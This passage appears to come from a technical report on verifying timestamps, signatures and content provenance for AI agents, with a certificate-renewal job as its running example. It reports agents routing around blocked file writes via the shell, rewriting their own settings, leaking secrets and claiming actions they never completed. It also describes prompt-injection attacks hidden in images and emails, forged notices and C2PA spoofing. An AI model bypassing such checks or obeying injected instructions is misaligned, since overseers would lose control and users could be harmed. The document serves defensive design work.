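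A token also does not show that the document is the only version. Someone could stamp one notice that ends the freeze on Monday and another that ends it on Tuesday, then later present whichever is more useful. A forecaster who stamps all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions is certain to have a timestamped set of correct predictions.

Two tokens don't always show which file came first, either. According to Adams and colleagues, a verifier can normally put them in order only if

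T₂ − T₁ > a₁ + a₂.

If two timestamp tokens are each accurate to within one second, times of 09:00:00 and 09:00:01 are too close to tell which token came first. An authority can set a flag in its tokens that guarantees their order regardless of accuracy.

### A report made between 09:50 and 10:00

In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain how to establish the earliest time a document could have been made. If it contains something nobody could have predicted before a certain moment, it must have been made after that moment.

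Suppose the agent renews the certificate on Monday and writes a report for the administrator. At 09:50 a public service publishes a new random value v of 256 bits, and the agent copies v into the report. An authority whose clock is accurate to one second stamps the report at 10:00:00. Let c be the time at which the finished report came into existence. The report contains v, so c can't be before 09:50. The token contains the report's hash, so c can't be after 10:00:01:

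09:50:00 ≤ c ≤ 10:00:01.

The upper limit depends on the authority's honesty, and the lower limit depends on v being unknown before 09:50. A share price would be a poor choice for v. If it had 1,000 plausible values, the author could prepare a report for each on Saturday and keep the one that matched. With 256 random bits, there are far too many possible values to do this. A nonce from the administrator would set the same lower limit, but only the administrator would know that it was new at 09:50, whereas anyone can look up a published value.

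Both limits apply to the finished file, not to what it describes. The agent could have written everything on Saturday except v. It could also have renewed the certificate at 08:55 on Monday, during the freeze, and written 09:55 in the report, which would still get the same token.

Proving both the earliest and latest time an event could have happened requires making the timestamp part of the event. Haber and Stornetta's example is a telephone switch that needs data from the previous call before it can process the next one. In the certificate job, the agent's renewal request to the certificate authority could be required to contain v. The request then couldn't have been made before 09:50, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

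### When the authority is dishonest

The RFC 3161 token format doesn't prevent the authority from signing a false time. On Wednesday, the authority could issue a token dated Sunday for a freeze extension written that Wednesday. The agent, which renewed the certificate on Monday, would then appear to have ignored an order. Anyone who stole the authority's key could do the same. Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft, nobody can trust any token made with that key unless there is a record of all genuine tokens or a second authority stamped the same file.

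Haber and Stornetta had already proposed a stronger protection, linked timestamps, ten years before the standard. Each new certificate includes data from the one before it. For request number n, from client idₙ with hash yₙ at time tₙ, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

When the next request arrives, the service also tells the client the identity of the next client. Someone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, check that it contains yₙ, and continue along the chain for as long as they like.

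The service can't give a document a future date, because it would need hashes that clients haven't sent yet. It can't backdate a document either, because clients already hold certificates from the earlier date, and the new hash isn't in them. But it can still invent a false chain, with false clients, that is longer than any doubter will follow.

Their other scheme needs no central service. The document's hash selects k other users at random, and each signs the hash together with the time. If a fraction ε of all users would help a forger, the forger needs about ε⁻ᵏ attempts to find a hash that selects only those users. If half of all users would help and k is 80, that is about 10²⁴ attempts. If 90% would help, k must be 527 for the same protection.

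Publishing hashes is a simpler way to deal with a false chain. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes how the company Surety has linked timestamps since 1995 and prints the current hash in the *New York Times*. To change an old entry without detection, Surety would have to replace the newspaper in every library. Bayer and colleagues made publication more efficient with hash trees like those in Roughtime, which let one published root cover a million documents.

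An append-only public log works on the same principle. The operator adds every entry to a tree and regularly publishes the root. A short list of hashes proves that an entry is under a root, and another proves that a newer root still covers everything under an older one, in the same order. If the agent's harness accepts only tokens in such a log, it rejects the false Sunday token because no root published on Sunday covers it. A log also limits the damage from a stolen key, since tokens under roots published before the theft can still be trusted.

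The protection depends on people keeping the old roots and comparing them. Otherwise the operator could show the administrator one log and the agent another. The log's precision also depends on how often the operator publishes a root. If the operator publishes one every hour, a dishonest authority can still shift a token's timestamp by up to an hour, which is enough to misstate whether a renewal happened before or after 09:00.

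Software publishers already use logs of this kind. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025) names Sigstore (a system for signing software), the Go programming language and Android firmware as examples.

Tokens also become less reliable with age, because hash functions and keys eventually become unsafe. The 2001 standard gives MD5 and SHA-1 as examples of hash functions, and researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same hash under each. The owner of an old document can renew its timestamp by having an authority stamp it again with a newer method. Bayer and colleagues point out that the new stamp must cover the document and the old token together. The 1991 paper had suggested stamping the old token alone, which fails if someone can make a second document with the same hash under the old function.

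### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, combines signatures and timestamps in a format for media files. C2PA's *Content Credentials* is the technical specification. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a manifest to the file, which typically contains:

- assertions about the file, for example that a camera took the picture at a certain place and time
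- a hash of the file's contents
- a claim that refers to the assertions and the hash, with the signer's signature
- an RFC 3161 token for that signature.

The signer and the time-stamping authority hold different keys, and C2PA (2025) describes separate lists of trusted certificates for the two. The photographer usually holds neither key. On a Google Pixel phone, the signing key is in a security chip. News publishers can sign with their own certificates, obtained through the IPTC, a news-industry standards body that keeps a list of verified publishers. A reader who trusts a content credential is therefore trusting a phone maker or a newspaper. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that validated provenance data does not prove that the content is true.

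In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) showed that someone who takes full control of a Pixel phone can make its chip sign any image, even though they can't copy the signing key out of the chip. One of his AI-generated pictures verified as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app, which had the highest security rating C2PA's certification programme offers. YouTube also labelled one of his uploaded videos as captured with a camera. Google apparently removed that label the day he published.

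PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a possible improvement from ETH Zurich, a sensor chip that signs each image at capture, before any other part of the camera can replace the image. Manufacturers would have to redesign their sensors to use it. "Foolproof" is too strong, because such a camera would still sign a photograph of a screen.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) also found problems with the timestamp. The timestamp authority makes the token after the file is signed, so the signed data can't refer to it, and an attacker can replace the token without invalidating anything. An honest authority would date the new token to the day of the request, so the swap makes the file look newer than it is. The new date is still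 correct as a "no later than" date, but it misleads because C2PA's verification tools display it without warning that it may not be the original.

The tools also disagree about which signatures are valid. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, one C2PA-approved tool reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. An unaltered image from an Arizona government pilot verified in January 2025 but no longer did a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. A timestamp could help because it lets a verifier judge a certificate as of the day of signing, but C2PA makes the timestamp optional.

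### A lottery ticket with the winning numbers

On 28 August 2026, the programmer David Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket some hours before the draw. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) explains that he edited the winning numbers into the photograph after the draw, deliberately badly, to make clear that he wasn't attempting fraud. The edited photograph's C2PA signature and timestamp both verify.

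He didn't break the signature or deceive the time-stamping authority. C2PA allows a manifest to exclude parts of the file from the hash, so the signer actually signs

H(file without the excluded parts).

Buchanan's manifest excluded all 3,995,383 bytes of the file from the hash. That left an empty string, which has the same hash whatever the picture. The claim signature covered that hash, and the timestamp token covered the claim signature. The token correctly showed that the signature existed before the draw, but the signature had no connection to the photograph. On 2 October, none of the verification tools he could find reported anything unusual.

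Exclusions have legitimate uses. The manifest is inside the file, so the hash can't cover the manifest's own signature. PNG files also contain checksums that software must correct after inserting the manifest. Camera makers also use exclusions for privacy, so that a photographer can delete the location later. Golaszewski and colleagues found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the location outside the signature for this reason. They changed the location, and a C2PA-approved tool displayed the false one without a warning.

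Buchanan argues that tools should do more than the easy check of rejecting a file whose manifest excludes everything, because a change to a small excluded part can completely alter how an image looks. He proposes that the specification should list exactly which parts of each file format a manifest may exclude, and that verification tools should enforce the list. Golaszewski and colleagues would protect every bit of the file and use additional signatures for later deletions.

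C2PA and the makers of the tools don't appear to have replied publicly to the lottery demonstration. The risk was not new to them, since Neal Krawetz, a co-author of the security analysis, had warned in June 2025 that anyone could alter excluded bytes undetected. C2PA's version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of the team's suggestions. But Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

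### Checking what the signature covers

A program that only asks whether a signature is valid would accept Buchanan's photograph. It needs to check two conditions:

Verify(pk, m, s) succeeds, and m determines every part of the file that the program will use.

In the lottery photograph, m didn't depend on any part of the image. For a text document such as the freeze notice, the harness can meet the second condition by removing everything the signature doesn't cover before passing the rest to the model. This is harder for an image, because removing a few bytes may leave a file that no program can open, so Buchanan wants a list for each format.

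Windows programs have had a similar weakness for more than a decade. Unmitigated Risk describes a genuine remote-support program, ScreenConnect, whose installer stored its server's address in a part of the file that the publisher's signature didn't cover. Attackers replaced the address with their own and disguised the installer as a desktop app from River Financial, a financial services company whose security team discovered the scheme. Windows still accepted the signature because the signed part hadn't changed. Microsoft had released a stricter check for a related flaw in 2013 but left it optional to avoid breaking older software. In 2022 it confirmed that the check would stay optional.

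### Whether agents check credentials on what they read

Developers can already give an agent a tool for checking content credentials. In May 2026, Digimarc announced a server that agents can call to verify C2PA credentials on files they receive and attach credentials to files they produce. Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* reports that Digimarc was starting with a small group of early partners. The announcement doesn't show that any agent in regular use calls the server before acting on a file.

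Google expanded its own checks in the same month. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) describes support for C2PA in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome, which helps people find out whether a picture is AI-generated or altered. This is different from an agent automatically checking every file it opens.

Guidance for developers gives little emphasis to signatures. RAND's advice on systems that retrieve documents for a language model focuses on filtering sources and scoring how trustworthy they seem, and it includes digital signatures and hashes in a longer list of ways to examine a document. There seems to be no public record of a deployed agent that routinely checks content credentials or RFC 3161 tokens on what it reads, although a company could have built one privately.

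An agent that accepted only documents with content credentials would also have very little to read. *C2PA Investigations*, a blog post by a supporter of the standard, describes how hard it was in 2025 to find one suitable photograph online that still had them. C2PA acknowledges that its design can't prevent someone from removing a manifest, so a missing credential isn't evidence of forgery. Most of what an agent reads is text, and according to Young and colleagues, C2PA's signed metadata works for text only in formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office files. The release manager could publish the freeze notice as a signed PDF, but a chat message extending the freeze would have no credential for the agent to check.

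## Where should an agent system check signatures, and what do they leave unproved?

Suppose the release manager signs every freeze notice and the time servers sign their replies. The agent system then has to verify the signatures. The model could do this by calling a verification program and reading the result, or the harness could do it before the model's request takes effect.

### Why the harness should verify signatures

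In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a mechanism that decides whether a program may use a file or another resource. He set three criteria for it:

- It checks every access, so a program can't get round it.
- The programs it controls can't tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for someone to verify that it works correctly.

Li and colleagues apply these criteria to defences for agents, and instructions in a prompt fail all three. A model given the instruction "verify the signature on every freeze notice" may overlook it or treat it as inapplicable. A forged notice reaches the model in the same input as the instruction, so the forger can counter the instruction by writing in the notice that someone has already verified it. Nobody can establish in advance how a large neural network will respond to every possible notice. Li and colleagues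 judge that training models to give some instructions priority over others partly helps with the first criterion, but not with the other two.

A short program in the harness can do much better. Some harnesses support hooks, programs that run before each tool call and can refuse it. A hook that runs Verify(pk, m, s) always gives the same answer for the same key, message and signature, whatever the message says. Li and colleagues rate hooks as meeting the first two criteria and partly meeting the third. They based these ratings on how each defence works rather than on attacks against it.

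The hook also needs the right public key. The key doesn't have to be secret, but an attacker who replaces it with their own can sign anything and the hook will accept it. In Li and colleagues' tests, all three coding agents could rewrite their own settings files in the mode that skips approval prompts. The tests didn't check whether the tools then used the new settings. Even so, a developer should keep the hook and the release manager's public key somewhere the agent can't write.

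### A check covers only its own path

Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the agent's working folder, even in the mode that skips approval prompts, but the agent's shell can still write there. When Li and colleagues had a real model attempt such a write, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The test had no attacker, and the model used the shell to finish its task.

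The same could happen in the certificate job. If the harness checks the time only when the agent calls a dedicated renewal tool, the agent can type the renewal command in the shell instead. The developer could try to detect renewal commands in the shell, but they can be written in many ways. It is safer to keep the renewal credential in a separate process that checks the time and then sends the request itself. The agent can still type a renewal command, but the certificate authority will reject any request that lacks the credential.

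A second language model is a weaker choice for this check. Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use one to approve or refuse actions. It reads the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and in Codex CLI it also reads tool output and the agent's justification. Li and colleagues didn't try to mislead these reviewers, so they didn't measure how often an attack would succeed. They saw Claude Code's reviewer wrongly refuse a harmless action on a test file, with a message that the agent could try another tool.

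### The certificate job with a check in the harness

When the model asks to renew the certificate, the check could work as follows:

1. The harness holds the request and gets signed time from several servers. From the replies it calculates the earliest and latest possible time.
2. A program verifies the signature on the newest freeze notice and reads the end of the freeze, Monday at 09:00, from a fixed field.
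3. The program compares the whole interval with the permitted window, which runs until the certificate expires on Wednesday at noon.
4. If the interval fits, the process that holds the credential renews the certificate. Otherwise the harness refuses and tells the model why.

The rule in step 3 is

Monday 09:00 ≤ earliest possible time, and latest possible time ≤ Wednesday 12:00.

The model's own idea of the time doesn't appear in it. With an interval six seconds wide, the results would be:

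| What the model concludes | Interval from signed time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It is Monday 10:00, according to a forged tool result | Saturday 11:59:59 to 12:00:05 | Refuse |
| The freeze has just ended | Monday 08:59:58 to 09:00:04 | Refuse, and try again a few seconds later |
| The freeze has just ended | Monday 09:00:01 to 09:00:07 | Allow |
| There is still a moment left | Wednesday 11:59:57 to 12:00:03 | Refuse |

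This shortens the agent's 51 hours by at most six seconds at each end. Delayed replies from the time servers can widen the interval and block the renewal, but they can't make it happen earlier.

The upper limit can go out of date between the check and the renewal, so the process should add to it the time that has passed on its monotonic timer. The lower limit stays valid because time only moves forward. The check should also run immediately before the renewal, in case the manager extends the freeze.

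Refusing at noon on Wednesday makes sense if the company's maintenance window closes then. If the only deadline is the certificate's expiry, a late renewal is better than none, and the administrator would probably want the harness to call a person rather than refuse.

The check can stop the model from acting too early, but it can't make the model act. An agent that mistakes the real date for part of a fictional scenario, as Gemini 3 sometimes did, might never ask to renew the certificate. The harness could start the agent once the verified time passes 09:00, or it could renew the certificate without a model, since ordinary software can do a routine renewal.

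### What to sign and who holds the key

The time servers and the release manager are outside the agent system. Three designs from 2026 add signatures or MACs inside it to protect what passes between the agent, its tools and its user.

| Design | What carries a signature or MAC | Who holds the key | What the system enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated prompts and context (February) | Each instruction, tool call and tool result | The agent, and each tool for its own results | An instruction can't have wider permissions than the one it came from |
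| Provenance binding (October) | A label on each tool result | The layer between the agents and their tools | Untrusted content can't lead to a critical action |
| Tool receipts (November) | A record of each tool call and its outcome | A separate proxy process | The agent's reply can't claim an action that has no matching receipt |

**Authenticated prompts.** While working on a user's request, an agent forms narrower instructions, such as "find the freeze notice". Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, have the agent sign each one. The signed instruction also carries the user's original request, the signature of the instruction it came from and a policy. The policy lists allowed resources A and denied resources D:

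A = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_company

D = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_company.

An instruction therefore has a permission only if the parent instruction, the tool and the company all allow it. A new instruction can have fewer permissions than its parent, but never more. If the administrator's request denies changes to the web server, a malicious page can't restore that permission by getting the agent to write a new instruction. A check in front of each tool verifies the signature and applies the policy.

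The design also links the steps of a session in a hash chain. Like a chain of MACs, the hash chain would expose a record inserted into a saved session.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. They don't say how many attacks or harmless requests they tested, and they postpone the full evaluation until a conference accepts the paper. One of the six categories is rewording, such as "find the authentication files" instead of "find the passwords". To catch this, an optional language model scores how far an instruction has moved from the user's request. They call this layer advisory, so the 100% detection rate for rewording doesn't have the same basis as detection by a failed signature check.

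The paper also claims that even an adversarial agent can't exceed its policy. But in the published procedure, the agent's key signs both the user's original request and the instructions that follow. An attacker with that key could apparently sign a more permissive request, leaving only the tool's and the company's policies to restrain the agent. The harness should therefore hold the key where the model can't reach it. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, whose platform the system builds on.

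**Provenance binding.** In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. They became readable only when one of the agent's tools decoded the image. The defence lets the agent read the hidden text but stops that text from leading to a critical action, such as sending an email or exporting passwords.

The defence runs in the layer that connects agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. When a decoding tool returns text, this layer labels the text untrusted, protects the label with a message authentication code (MAC) and records it in a ledger that the agents can't edit. Anything a tool produces from untrusted input is untrusted too. Before a critical action, the layer checks what went into the call and what has entered the agent's context, and refuses the call if it finds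 anything untrusted.

The test used 24 hidden instructions, combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of disguising the wording. Without a defence, all 24 led to a leak. A keyword filter and a pattern-matching filter each let 15 through, and provenance binding let none through. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24, so the MAC made no difference while everything stayed inside one system.

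Yocam and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Without the MAC, an agent that relayed a result to another system could change its label from untrusted to trusted. Without the ledger, a compromised agent could take a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file and attach it to a call that the hidden instruction had prompted. That label's MAC was valid, so checking the MAC alone would have allowed the call.

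The result of zero follows from the rule and is little evidence about models, because the layer makes the same decision whichever model proposes the call. The tests also used a very small model. The evidence about ordinary work is even weaker. The paper reports that an approval step raised completion of legitimate tasks from 67% to 100%, but there were only three tasks. One of them needed an invoice number that a tool had read from an image, and the layer blocked the payment until an authorised approval cleared that number.

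The developer also has to list the decoding tools correctly. The system trusts the results of any unlisted tool unless the tool's inputs were untrusted, and the attack succeeded when the researchers left a decoder off the list. To protect the certificate job from malicious web pages, the developer would have to add the browsing tool to the list.

**Tool receipts.** An agent might tell the administrator that it has renewed the certificate when the call timed out. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a proxy, a separate process, between the agent and its tools. For each call, the proxy signs a receipt that records the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the output, and whether the call succeeded, failed, crashed or never ran. Before the user sees the agent's reply, other software checks its claims of completed actions against the receipts.

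The cryptographic part did what it should. The software rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered, and it recorded the correct outcome for all 40 calls in a test with deliberate faults. Comparing receipts with ordinary prose was much harder:

| Test | Unsupported claims caught | Acceptable replies wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 stored examples | 118 of 122 | 13 of 128 | 93.2% |
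| 60 replies after live tool calls | 25 of 26 | 13 of 34 | 76.7% |

On the live replies, six false alarms came from tool names the software didn't recognise. The other seven came from sentences in which the agent correctly said it had tried something and failed. A language model with 12 billion parameters, given the same replies and a list of the calls that had run, reached 80%, which is not significantly different statistically from the software's result. The software is much faster and needs no graphics card.

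Maxwell also notes that the receipts are complete only if the agent has no shell or web tool outside the proxy, and that most coding agents have both. Maxwell founded the company Roll Solo and publishes the software as open source.

### Which model providers sign tool calls

A model's provider could sign its output before the harness receives it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared four providers using their documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026:

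| Provider | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocks of the model's reasoning |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3 models |
| OpenAI | No tool calls, although it can enforce their structure |
| Amazon (Bedrock) | No individual tool calls, although it keeps an audit log |

The harness sends the signed block back with the next request, and the provider uses the signature to check that its own model produced the block. Google's Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing.

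The program that receives a tool call can't use the signature in the same way. Ansari describes a stronger form of provenance that third parties can verify, but says no provider has deployed it. In the certificate job, the renewal process couldn't check that a call came from Gemini, so the harness would need its own key. A provider's signature wouldn't expose the forged message in the saved session either, because that message is attributed to the user and the provider signs only what its model wrote.

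Ansari rates this kind of signing as deployable today because two of the four providers already have it. A second, independent rater placed it one step lower on the four-point scale.

### What hardware-attested records add

The administrator may also want evidence that the harness ran the time check. The harness could sign a statement that it did, but anyone who controls the machine could change the harness and still use its key. Hardware attestation addresses this with a key built into the processor. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash, so a remote verifier can compare it with the hash of the approved version.

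The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would govern TRACE, an open specification for records of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links an agent's runtime environment and software to the policies that applied, the classes of data involved and the tools the agent used. TRACE relies on AMD processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators cannot read it. OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of protected computing, developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

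With a TRACE record, the administrator could confirm that the approved harness was running with the freeze rule switched on, but not that the rule contained the right date. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration connected the test machines to the internet. Attestation could have accurately recorded that configuration, but somebody would still have had to notice that it was wrong.

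A record of the harness also does not prove which model answered its requests. Ansari found that none of the four providers offered model attestation through their APIs, although the hardware for it exists.

If the agent calls a renewal service run by another company, the TRACE record can show that the agent made the call, but what happened next depends on that company. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that TRACE lets companies prove what their agents "actually did", which is too strong for actions outside the protected machine. The reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after its introduction in June, but such counts usually include automated downloads, so they don't show how many agents use it.

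### When the signer is wrong

A signature doesn't prove that its signer is honest or well informed. Maxwell gives the example of a tool server that reports success for an action it never carried out. The proxy accurately records this response, so the receipt is false even though its signature is valid.

For some claims, the harness can check the result directly. After a certificate renewal, it can connect to the company's website from outside and read the certificate the server presents. The certificate authority's signature covers the new expiry date, so a dishonest renewal tool can't invent it. Checking an email or a payment is harder, because the only evidence may be in another company's records.

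The release manager can also sign the wrong date by mistake. The company could require several people to confirm the end of a freeze. If each of three people independently gets the date wrong 2% of the time, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.02³ = 0.000008,

or 8 in a million. If all three copied the date from the same calendar, it is still 2%. Separate keys show that there were three signers, but not that they had three sources.

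Software can detect some of this copying. Maxwell's program groups web pages that repeat the same story, so that they count as one source. It grouped the copies correctly when about 15% of the wording differed. When about 30% differed, it succeeded for only 40% of the stories, and when about 45% differed, it succeeded for none. An attacker who rewrites each copy can still make one source look like several.

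Dishonest signers may also work together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system in which agents from different organisations sign their requests and keep signed records of their actions. One attack in the paper uses agents that each have genuine permission and whose joint actions look like normal business between the organisations. Fixed access rules can't easily stop this, but the signed records help investigators afterwards by showing which agent took each action.

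### Stolen keys

A thief with the release manager's key can sign a notice that ends the freeze immediately, and the harness will accept it. The company can reduce this risk by limiting how long the key works and what it can authorise.

The thief can use the key until it expires or the harness receives notice that it was revoked, whichever comes first. If the manager notices the theft and revokes the key after two hours, and the harness fetches the list of revoked keys once a day, the harness may accept forged notices for up to 26 hours. A key that lasts eight hours limits misuse to eight hours, but the manager needs a new one every working day. An attacker who can block messages could also block the revocation list, so the harness should reject signatures when its copy of the list is too old.

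Revocation is harder when agents belong to different organisations. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, each organisation runs its own certificate authority, with no common one above them. News of a stolen key therefore has to reach every member, and a member that misses it will keep accepting the key.

A system can limit what a stolen key can authorise by assigning each key a single role. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) does this for a chain of programs that handle an agent's request. One key is for granting permission for a task, another for vouching for the source of a piece of data, and a third only for converting a request into another format. An attacker who steals the converter's key can impersonate the converter but can't grant permission for a new task. Stealing a key that grants permission still defeats the protection that depends on that key.

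Zheng and Yang tested the system with 2,560 attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas of use, with 20 variations of each. They assumed in every attack that the attacker already controlled the model. The full system allowed no harmful actions, while the best of the incomplete versions allowed them in 65.6% of attacks. The full system also allowed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. Zheng and Yang, who co-founded ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the checks, and they point out that the results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

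The agent could also leak a key from the environment variables of another process under the same user account. When Li and colleagues asked the agents to read a secret stored there, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent always masked it. Keeping the key in a separate process is therefore not enough. If the key is in a file, Maxwell recommends running the proxy under its own user account or in a container, so that the agent's programs can't open the file.

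### Genuine content with harmful instructions

Suppose an agent receives a signed email from a certificate supplier that quotes the price of a new certificate and also tells the agent to forward the company's customer list. The signature is valid and the email did come from the supplier's mail system, though an intruder may have written it. The harness can verify the signature to confirm where the email came from, but the supplier has no authority to tell the agent to forward the list.

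The agent can't ignore the whole email, because it needs the price. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) addresses this problem by separating two uses of outside content. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the report, so the file's identifier may come from a tool result. If that result also contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would add a recipient the user never approved.

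The paper's system, SARA, marks tool results that suggest an action and records which action or value came from them. When the agent later proposes a call with real effects, SARA looks for support in the user's request and in earlier steps it authorised. Repeating a suggestion later in the session doesn't give it authority. In four main evaluation settings, built from AgentDojo and the newer benchmark AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

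SARA has to judge what a request means and can get it wrong, which makes it harder to verify, in Anderson's sense, than a program that compares two dates. SARA also doesn't cover cases where a user tells an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for payments. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. A line in the invoice that redirects the money to account C should therefore have no effect. The controller compares the proposed payment with an alternative, such as paying B or refusing, and chooses the one it rates higher. It learns from the outcomes of past decisions instead of having the rule programmed in, so a developer can measure how often it follows the rule but can't guarantee that it always will.

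A fixed rule is enough for the freeze notice. The harness can accept the release manager's signature for the dates of a freeze and nothing else. If the notice also contains a request for the agent to delete old backups, the signature does not authorize that request.

### Summaries and other changes to signed text

A signature covers exact text, and agents constantly rewrite what they read. Suppose the signed notice says that the freeze ends on Monday for most systems and on Tuesday for web servers, and the agent summarises it as "the freeze ends on Monday". The manager's signature won't verify on the summary. The harness could add its own signature, but this would show only that the agent produced the summary.

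The simplest answer is to leave the summary out of the decision. The program that checks the time can verify the original notice and read the date for web servers from its own field. The summary can include the notice's hash so that anyone who doubts the summary can find the original. Reading fields directly works for dates, amounts and names, but much of what agents read has no fixed fields.

Some changes follow a rule that a program can check. For example, a payment request may name a merchant by a short alias, which another program replaces with a bank account number. If an attacker controls that program, it can insert the attacker's account and sign the result. Zheng and Yang therefore require a separately signed directory entry that connects the alias to the account, and their verifier checks the inserted account against that entry. This check still depends on the directory being correct.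 No comparable check exists for a summary of a notice, because no fixed rule determines which summaries are correct.

For free text, the harness can at least record that it came from an external source. In Yan and colleagues' scheme, anything the agent writes after reading external content also counts as external, including its own reasoning, so a summary of a web page can't gain the authority of the user's request. But most agents read something external early in a job, so nearly everything they write afterward would count as external. A strict harness would refuse many useful actions or repeatedly ask the administrator for approval.

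The label can also get lost. Yocam and colleagues' layer tracks untrusted content through every message it handles, but not through a paraphrase that an agent sends by another route. The layer also protects only actions. A hidden instruction that can't trigger an email may still distort the summary the administrator reads and lead them to approve the wrong action. The harness can reduce this risk by showing the original signed notice alongside the agent's account whenever it asks for approval.
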